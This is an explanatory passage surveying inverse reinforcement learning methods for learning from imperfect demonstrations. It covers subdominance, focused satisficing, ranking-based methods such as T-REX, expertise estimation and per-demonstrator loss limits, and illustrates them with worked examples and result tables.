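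Ziebart and colleagues also measured how far each trajectory was from the test demonstrations, using suboptimality, L1 distance and subdominance without the margin. They repeated the calculation with three sets of weights: w and α from the subdominance method, and the maximum-entropy weights. With either w or α, the subdominance method's trajectory had much lower subdominance, while the maximum-entropy trajectory had lower suboptimality.

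The maximum-entropy weights emphasized suboptimality over subdominance, which made them a poorer guide to the good demonstrations. Even under these weights, the maximum-entropy trajectory was further from the demonstrations than the other method's trajectory on all three measures. The maximum-entropy method had matched the demonstrations' average features in training, but that match applies to the whole distribution of trajectories, and the single most likely trajectory does not reflect the distribution's variation.

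The demonstrations' excess cost over the peak was certain to be the largest possible, because the peak has the lowest possible cost under the maximum-entropy weights. The subdominance result is more informative. Under the same weights, the peak costs less overall than the rival trajectory, but on the features where each is worse than the demonstrations, the peak exceeds them by more than the rival does. The L1 distance result follows from the other two.

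### Removing the slowest movements

To test whether outliers caused the poor result, the researchers removed various percentages of the slowest training movements in each task and retrained both methods.

The maximum-entropy trajectory improved, most sharply when the first and worst movements were removed, and at its best dominated 72% of the test demonstrations. This supports the explanation that outliers had distorted its weights. A simple filter therefore recovered most of the difference between 50% and 78%. But the filter relied on completion time as a good sign of quality, and in more complex tasks time may be only one of several competing aims.

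The subdominance method slowly got worse as the researchers cleaned the training data, and the maximum-entropy method overtook it once they had removed 70% of the movements. Ziebart and colleagues explain that the cleaning had removed support demonstrations resembling some of those in the test set. Slow movements tend to have low squared velocities, so they may well be the hardest to beat on that feature. When the researchers cleaned the test data in the same way, the subdominance method stayed ahead at every level of cleaning.

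The reversal matters in practice because "low quality" in this experiment meant slow. A person who moves slowly to save effort is making a different trade-off rather than an error. If a researcher deletes such people's demonstrations, the subdominance method loses the information it needs to satisfy them.

### Learning from a single task

The last test measured how much the learned behaviour depends on the training sample. For each of the 100 test tasks, the researchers trained each method on that task alone and compared the resulting trajectory with the one learned from all 200 training tasks. The extra cost, calculated with the weights from the full training set, averaged 3.68% for maximum entropy and 1.03% for subdominance.

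This suggests that the subdominance method needs less data to converge, though each method was close to its full-data result after one task. The costs use different weights for the two methods, so they are not fully comparable. The two methods' errors were only moderately correlated across tasks (0.5, or 0.3 without one outlier), so the methods often had trouble with different tasks.

### How far to trust the comparison

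The test is close to what the subdominance method trains for. The main result is the share of demonstrations the method dominates, and its training loss is an upper bound on the share it fails to dominate. Maximum entropy instead trains to make the recorded movements probable. The study did not compare how well the two methods predict new movements, and the subdominance method produces no probabilities for predicting them.

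The result is still relevant because many researchers use maximum-entropy weights to produce good behaviour by running the lowest-cost trajectory. For that use, it is reasonable to measure the share of people whose own movement was no better than the machine's. The cleaning experiment also gives evidence about the cause of the failure, and this evidence doesn't depend on which method performed better.

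The setting was favourable in other ways. Cursor movement has simple, known dynamics, and almost any clumsiness raises the six features. A controller also has no tremor or reaction time, so part of the 78% reflects the difference between a computed path and a human hand. Both methods had this advantage, so the gap of 28 percentage points is more meaningful than either figure alone. Ziebart invented the maximum-entropy method and co-invented the newer one, so he had no obvious reason to run the older method badly, but an independent replication on another task would strengthen the evidence a lot.

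*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) gives a way to judge a figure such as 78%. If no two people have identical results, at most 22% of people can dominate 78% of the group. The true share is probably much smaller, because most pairs of people differ in their trade-offs, so neither dominates the other.

Memarrast and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions about people, such as predicting who will reoffend. The features are the error rate and three measures of unequal treatment between groups. Several common definitions of fairness are mathematically impossible to satisfy at once, and people disagree about how to weigh them, so the researchers try to beat existing decisions on all four measures. On two standard datasets, with and without added noise, their classifier beat 96 to 100% of the reference decisions on every measure. An older method also reached 100% in one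 of the four tests, and algorithms had produced the reference decisions, so the result is little evidence of whether the classifier would beat human judges. Memarrast and colleagues also warn that decisions may beat prejudiced ones on every measure and still be unfair.

### From cost weights to learned policies

The cursor method has to find the lowest-cost trajectory again at every update, which is impractical for many robots and games. Focused satisficing, the 2025 method by Shah and colleagues, removes the cost function. It uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses actions, with subdominance as the penalty.

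Shah and colleagues call a trajectory acceptable to someone if its cost under that person's weights is below a threshold. If a demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, any trajectory that dominates it must be acceptable to them too. The researcher can conclude this without knowing the threshold or the weights, even if these change between demonstrations.

One version compares short sections of trajectories instead of whole trajectories, so when a pilot flies well and then crashes, the flying before the crash can still be a useful example.

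Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately imperfect program. The first table shows how often each method's behaviour dominated demonstrations kept out of training, divided by how often one randomly chosen demonstration dominated another. A value of 1 means the method did no better than copying a random demonstration. The last column shows the version that compares whole trajectories and trains in the simulator.

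| Task | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | GAIL | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.40 | 1.63 |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 0.00 | 1.12 | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 8.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.44 |

Focused satisficing was the only one of these methods to score above 1 on every task, but GAIL or behavioural cloning scored much higher on three tasks. On Lunar Lander, focused satisficing was barely better than a random demonstration.

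The simulators also have a true score, which the imitators had no access to. The next table gives the average true score. Its last row uses demonstrations from non-experts playing with a game controller.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | GAIL | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 70 | 15 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 164 | −416 | 256 | 268 |
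| Hopper | 858 | 671 | 11 | 601 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,283 | 768 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 526 | −3 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −75 | −197 | −254 | 193 |

Focused satisficing beat the demonstrations' average in every row. The result with human players is the most relevant to imperfect demonstrations. Focused satisficing scored 193 there, modestly above the players' 173, and the other methods all scored below zero. Its variants that compared short sections scored only 6 and −76. The researchers did little tuning of any method, so some of the poor results may be due to the settings. T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked by quality, did better on the hopper, scoring 2,657 with the same cost features.

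The two tables show that a policy can have a high dominance rate and still a low true score if the features are badly chosen. GAIL had the highest dominance rate on the hopper but a lower true score than the demonstrations, as did behavioural cloning on the walker. A variant of focused satisficing that learned its own features had the best dominance rate on Lunar Lander, 2.24, but an average score of −269.

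One possible reason is that feature counts add up over time, so failing early keeps them low. Shah and colleagues give an example in which every state costs 10 until the task succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four such states totals 40, while an attempt that fails after three totals 30 and so dominates it. When the features have this flaw and training starts from a random policy, they add a fixed cost for each missing step up to a set length.

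Shah and colleagues also removed the best or worst 10 to 40% of the synthetic demonstrations. Focused satisficing generally held up better than T-REX and AIRL as the demonstrations got worse, except on the half-cheetah, where T-REX did very well. *Minimally Subdominant Decision Transformer* (Shah and Ziebart, 2024) used subdominance to learn from stored data alone. The method's average score was 65 on nine robot datasets, compared with 75 for a similar method that had access to the true reward.

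Focused satisficing learns a policy and a set of α values. Besides the optimal controller, it gives up a cost function that a researcher could interpret as a person's trade-offs or use to plan in a new environment.

It also does not aim to reproduce different styles of behaviour. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pairing samples of the imitator's behaviour with individual demonstrations, so that each style can have a counterpart. A 2026 study from the same group, *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, starts from people's rankings of behaviour instead of demonstrations. In a simulated navigation task, two rankers disagreed about whether to avoid certain regions. Training on a weighted combination of their rewards produced a single style that left one ranker worse off than before, but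 the new method improved the result for both.

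## Other ways to learn from imperfect demonstrations

Subdominance can handle poor demonstrations because the researcher knows in advance which direction is worse for each feature. Data cleaning works when a simple measure, such as speed, identifies the bad demonstrations. Other methods also need outside information, since behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which choices were mistakes. Some need only a guess at how many different aims the demonstrators had. Others require the researcher to know who made each demonstration, which demonstrations are better, or how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour.

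### Sorting demonstrations by aim

A driver may head calmly to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next, and the recordings don't show which trip was which. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, learned a separate set of weights for each aim from unlabelled trips like these. The researcher chooses the number of aims, K, and the algorithm starts from K random sets of weights. It then repeats two steps:

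1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each aim. This is proportional to the aim's current share of the data times the trajectory's probability under that aim's weights.
2. Set each aim's share to the average of these probabilities. Then refit its weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that aim.

This is expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering procedure, and step 2 can use almost any inverse reinforcement learning method, including maximum entropy.

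In the one-step example where half the demonstrators move about −9 and half about −3, a single fit peaks at −6. The mixture with K = 2 recovers each group's weights when the moves within each group vary a little.

The same compromise can occur when a machine acts for somebody new. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the sets of weights, counting each in proportion to the probability that the new person has that aim. If both aims are equally likely and each group's movements have a variance of 0.25, the averaged weights are 1.2 on distance and 0.8 on effort, and the best movement is again −6. If the features leave out an obstacle at −6, the machine hits it. In longer tasks, the person's first few actions usually show which aim is more likely.

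Mixtures also keep accidents from distorting the weights fitted to good demonstrations. A group of overshoots around −12 with the same scatter gets its own weights, 2.4 on distance and −0.4 on effort. But the negative weight implies that these people enjoy effort, so the researcher still has to identify the overshoots as mistakes.

The result depends on the number of groups, K, and on the random initial weights. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of groups grow with the data. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) replaces the random initial weights with a start from groups of demonstrations that have similar feature counts.

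### Costs that vary at random

A mixture gives each group fixed costs, whereas Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the cost of the same action in the same state vary from one occasion to the next. For example, the cost might vary for a robot handling fragile objects because it touches them slightly differently each time. They compare whole distributions of total cost because averages would hide this variation.

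Their comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. In terms of costs, the demonstrator dominates the imitator if, for every threshold z, the demonstrator's total cost exceeds z no more often than the imitator's does. The loss measures how far this fails:

∫ [P(demonstrator's cost > z) − P(imitator's cost > z)]₊ dz

Suppose a commuter spends 20 minutes on every trip, and an imitator spends 10 or 30 at random. For thresholds between 10 and 20 minutes, the commuter always exceeds the threshold and the imitator exceeds it half the time, which gives a loss of 5.

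The learned cost distribution should make this loss small. Training the imitator on the same loss is intractable, so Wu and colleagues substitute a standard measure of risk, which requires the researcher to choose an attitude to risk beforehand. In the main experiments, the imitator improves the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. Wu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on simulated robots, using only stored data.

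The method represents variability better than ordinary maximum entropy, but it does not identify mistakes. It still searches for costs under which the demonstrator does at least as well as the imitator, so it would model a driver who sometimes gets lost as one with unpredictable costs.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the researcher knows who made each demonstration, the model can give each person a separate noise level. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also give each person a bias. Everyone shares the true weights w, but demonstrator i acts on w + dᵢ, with precision βᵢ. On a deterministic map,

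pᵢ(ξ) ∝ exp(−βᵢ(w + dᵢ)·f(ξ))

A precision of zero means that the person chooses at random, and a very high one means that the person almost always takes the best option by their own, possibly mistaken, weights. The algorithm fits everything by maximum likelihood. If Eᵢ[f] is the model's expected feature counts for demonstrator i and f̄ᵢ is that person's actual average, the gradients are:

- for the shared weights w: Σ βᵢ(Eᵢ[f] − f̄ᵢ)
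- for the bias dᵢ: βᵢ(Eᵢ[f] − f̄ᵢ)
- for the precision βᵢ: (w + dᵢ)·(Eᵢ[f] − f̄ᵢ)

Precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared weights. A person's precision rises when the cost of their demonstrations, computed with their own estimated weights, is lower than the model predicts.

The shared weights are not unique, because adding any vector to w and subtracting it from every dᵢ leaves each person's weights unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that w could even be fitted as zero, with the biases accounting for everything, and they offer no guarantee of recovering the true weights. To address this, they penalize the squared biases. If the noise levels are fixed and the penalty applies directly to the dᵢ, the fitted biases sum to zero, so w is the average of the individual weights. This works well when people err in different directions, but if every driver wrongly believes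 that the bridge is jammed, the shared weights include that false belief.

Their main test of recovered rewards was favourable in this respect. They simulated five demonstrators at a time on a small grid and drew the biases from a normal distribution centred on zero. Their method performed 30.3% better than maximum entropy on average across 121 combinations of precision and bias, and its advantage was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased.

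On Lunar Lander, a harder task, the method learned from stored demonstrations by inconsistent and biased programs and scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator. The same learner without the expertise model scored 0.81 times as much as that demonstrator. In the video game Qbert, another harder task, adding recordings of human players to a program's demonstrations raised the method's score from 8,049 to 9,336, while the plain learner's rose only from 8,092 to 8,182. The human players were skilled, but their recordings had different colours and timing from the simulator, so this test is about mismatched data more than poor play.

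### How bad demonstrators can outvote a good one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues analyse a simpler model without biases, in which the researcher sets each demonstrator's precision in advance, based on that demonstrator's assumed quality. They prove that this model can fail with only two actions.

Suppose one good driver takes the right road on 95% of trips, and m bad drivers always take the wrong one. Let Δ be the extra cost of the wrong road in the fitted model, and let β₁ and β₂ be the precisions of the good driver and of each bad one. If every driver counts equally, the log-likelihood is

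0.95 ln σ(β₁Δ) + 0.05 ln σ(−β₁Δ) + m ln σ(−β₂Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Its slope at Δ = 0 is negative when m is greater than 0.9β₁/β₂. Since the function is concave, the fitted Δ is then negative, and the wrong road gets the lower fitted cost. Ten bad drivers are enough to cause this even if the researcher gives the good driver ten times the precision of a bad one. If β₁ is 10, β₂ is 1 and Δ can range from −1 to 1, 25 bad drivers push the fitted Δ below −0.5.

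Estimating the precisions from the data makes the result worse in this example. Suppose the data come from the good driver and a single bad one, still without biases. If the right road has the lower cost, the best fit has the bad driver choosing at random, and the total log-likelihood is −0.20 − 0.69 = −0.89. If the wrong road has the lower cost, the best fit has the bad driver always choosing correctly and the good driver choosing at random, which gives −0.69. Maximum likelihood therefore prefers the wrong road, because a driver who always makes the same mistake is more consistent than one who is right 95% of the time. With biases added, either road could have the lower cost, and which one does can't be determined from the data.

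### Ranking the demonstrations

A ranking supplies what this example lacks, namely the information that one demonstration is better than another. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which chooses costs that explain the ranking. It models the probability that a person ranks ξ above ξ′ as

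exp(−cost(ξ)) / (exp(−cost(ξ)) + exp(−cost(ξ′)))

and maximises the probability of the observed comparisons. The average of the demonstrations plays no part, so the learned behaviour can be much better than any of them.

For example, suppose the one-step recordings contain only the movements −4, −5 and −6, all of which stop well short of the target. Under the true weights of 1.8 on distance and 0.2 on effort, their costs are 68, 50 and 36. Maximum entropy matches their average and has its peak at −5. The ranking shows that moving further is better. If the weights can't be negative, the ranking method puts all the weight on distance and chooses −10. This has a true cost of 20, compared with 36 for the best demonstration and a lowest possible cost of 18. The method goes slightly too far because nothing in the ranking showed that effort mattered.

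A bad demonstration now helps locate the best movement. Suppose the researcher adds an overshoot of −13 and ranks it below −6 but above −4. In this example, a movement costs more the further it is from the best one. The best movement must therefore be closer to −6 than to −13, and closer to −13 than to −4, so it lies between −9.5 and −8.5. Feature matching would average the four movements, giving −7.

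Brown and colleagues used neural networks to compute the costs and trained them on pairs of short sections taken from ranked trajectories. On simulated robots and Atari games, the learned behaviour often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The method still worked when some of the rankings were wrong. In the robot tests, though, the simulator supplied the true scores used for ranking. For real demonstrations, a person usually has to do the ranking. This takes less work if the demonstrations come from a learner who gradually improves, because later attempts can count as better than earlier ones.

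*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which needs no human rankings. It first clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone and ranks the noisier versions lower. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not steadily lower performance in complex tasks. For instance, a driver who avoids a good bridge out of habit might do better with a few random turns. The paper also points out that both methods fix the learned reward before training the imitator, which may then reach states that no demonstration covered.

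Kim and colleagues also give a counterexample for rankings. A good demonstrator always takes action 1, two mediocre ones nearly always take action 2, and a bad one always takes action 3. There are three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. The method divides a fixed total reward of 1 among the actions. Two comparisons favour action 2 and only one favours action 1, so the best fit gives the whole reward to action 2, although action 1 is optimal.

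This counterexample depends on leaving out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones. If both are included, as they would be in a complete ranking, the best fit gives the whole reward to action 1. The example therefore shows a problem with incomplete comparisons more than with ranking in general. Kim and colleagues also point out that ranking methods don't apply when demonstrators are equally good overall but have different specialities.

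### Concentrating on the comparisons a model gets wrong

Comparisons are also the usual data for inferring the reward a language model has learned. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models to write less toxic text, then tried to reconstruct the reward used in the fine-tuning. For each prompt, they paired an answer from the original model with one from the fine-tuned model and treated the fine-tuned model's answer as the better one.

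A "failure" in this method is a pair of answers that the reconstructed reward currently ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. During training, the algorithm flags a pair as a failure when the difference in scores is small or negative or, if labels are available, when the scores contradict them. The reward is the sum of a base trained on all pairs and a correction trained only on the failures. The correction has to separate the two answers more sharply, and its influence declines during training.

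Patel and colleagues used 20,000 pairs for each model. The models had 135 million to 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The next table gives results for the largest model. AUC is the probability that the learned reward scores a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one. The last column gives the learned reward's distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and level, so lower is better.

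| Method | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In these figures, the version without labels separates good answers from bad ones best, but its reward is furthest from the true one. This contradicts Patel and colleagues' claim that this version recovers the reward most faithfully. Its reward is also furthest from the true one when they replace maximum entropy with a maximum-margin method.

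A possible reason is that in some failures the two answers are nearly equal in quality, or the fine-tuned answer is no better. Forcing a wide gap between such answers distorts the scores. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat ambiguity as error. They also prove that the extra constraints rule out some possible rewards, but a wrong constraint may rule out the true one.

The learned rewards were still useful for training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model again with the failure-aware reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% with the standard reconstruction and 4% with the true reward.

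### Limiting how bad each demonstrator can be

The most demanding kind of extra information is an upper limit, for each demonstrator, on how much more their behaviour costs than the best possible behaviour. With these limits, the researcher doesn't need a noise model and keeps only the cost functions that satisfy all of them.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, combined such limits with an expert known to be optimal. In the commute example, a driver who takes the ring road every day shows only that a turn costs more than 40 seconds. Suppose a second driver takes the back streets, and the researcher knows this wastes at most two minutes by the first driver's standards. If a turn costs c minutes, the back streets cost 6c − 4 minutes more than the ring road, so c is at most 1. Together, the two drivers' choices show that a turn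 costs between 40 and 60 seconds.

A less skilled expert helps only if it does something the optimal expert doesn't, and helps most when the limit is tight. Poiani and colleagues also show that using this information can require more data, especially when the less skilled experts rarely take some of their actions.

Kim and colleagues removed the need for an optimal expert. For each demonstrator k, they require that

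(average cost of demonstrator k) − (lowest achievable average cost) ≤ εₖ

and keep the cost functions that satisfy this for every k. Averages here give less weight to later steps. The method also has to fix the overall scale of the costs, since the limits would otherwise mean nothing. A linear program can then search the remaining cost functions efficiently. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and does so exactly when some remaining cost function gives that person a loss above their limit.

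In the two-road example, suppose the good driver's average loss is limited to 0.05 and each bad driver's to 1. If the wrong road had a lower cost, the good driver would lose 95% of the difference on average, so the difference can be at most 0.053. The bad drivers' limit of 1 rules out nothing, so adding more bad drivers has no effect.

### When the limits are enough

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the largest loss that any remaining cost function assigns to the truly optimal behaviour. Both assume that the limits are correct.

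One guarantee applies when a mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The loss is then at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d and d* give the shares of time that the mixture and the optimal policy spend on each combination of state and action, and ε is the mixture's average limit. For the good driver alone this is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, compared with an actual worst case of 0.053.

The other guarantee doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but together the demonstrators must rule out every seriously wrong cost function, meaning one that gives the optimal behaviour a loss above some tolerance δ. A demonstrator rules out such a function if two conditions hold for some correct cost function. The demonstrator's loss under the correct function must be within δ of the limit, and the gap between the demonstrator's loss and that of the optimal behaviour must be larger under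 the wrong function than under the correct one. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong function then exceeds the limit.

For example, three drivers might pass the same three junctions, each taking the wrong turning at a different one. Every wrong turning has a true extra cost of 1/3, and the method fixes the scale so that the absolute values of the three cost differences add up to 1. If the researcher limits each driver's loss to 1/3, only the true costs satisfy all three limits, even though every driver makes a mistake. With a limit of 0.5, the exact costs are uncertain, but no wrong turning can appear to have a lower cost than the right one. A limit of 0.6 makes that error possible, while no costs satisfy a limit of 0.3.

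Maximum entropy would also prefer the correct turn at each junction, because two of the three drivers take it. If each driver instead knew only one junction and went wrong at the other two, each driver's true loss would be 2/3. With a limit of 2/3, reversing all the costs would also satisfy every condition, since each driver would then lose only 1/3, and an upper limit can't exclude costs that make the demonstrators look better than they are.

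For the same reason, a cost function that assigns the same cost to everything always passes. Kim and colleagues suggest adding two kinds of constraint: a penalty on actions that nobody demonstrated, and known gaps in performance between pairs of demonstrators. They then choose the cost function in the set that maximises the difference between the average demonstrator and a baseline that the researcher believes to be much worse, such as random behaviour.

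This choice can go wrong even when the guarantee holds. With one good driver, ten bad ones and a random baseline, the average demonstrator mostly takes the wrong road. The rule therefore sets the learned cost of that road 0.053 below that of the right road, the largest gap the limits allow, and a planner would take the wrong road on every trip. The guarantees limit how bad the right behaviour looks under the learned costs, but even a small error there can still lead to behaviour that is very bad under the true costs.

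### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 random maps of a 20 × 20 grid. Each map had 20 portals that moved a traveller from one square to another, and an optimal traveller knew them all. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the last, who knew all 20. In the other test, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Demonstrators ignored the portals they didn't know. The table gives the loss of optimal behaviour under the learned reward.

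| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Limits on loss | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Limits on loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most for imperfect demonstrations. No demonstrator knew more than a twentieth of the portals, yet the method combined their knowledge, while maximum entropy hardly improved. The maximum-entropy model used the same noise level for everyone, so the comparison did not test a version that estimates each demonstrator's expertise. It also did not measure how well a traveller would do by following the learned rewards.

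The second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators named only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the learned scores placed a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. It averaged 0.702 for the method with limits and 0.323 for maximum entropy, while guessing would give 0.5. For the method with limits, it rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

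Maximum entropy did badly because most of the data it learned from was the word "unknown". The other method had the extra advantage of a baseline answer that replaced every tool name with "unknown", so the demonstrators differed from the baseline only in their correct tool names. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the limits and how much from this well-chosen baseline.

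In practice, the hardest requirement is knowing the limits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they set the limit to 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments. When the true values are unknown, they suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking performance on separate data and watching for violated constraints. That check requires an independent way to recognise good behaviour, which the researcher often lacked in the first place.
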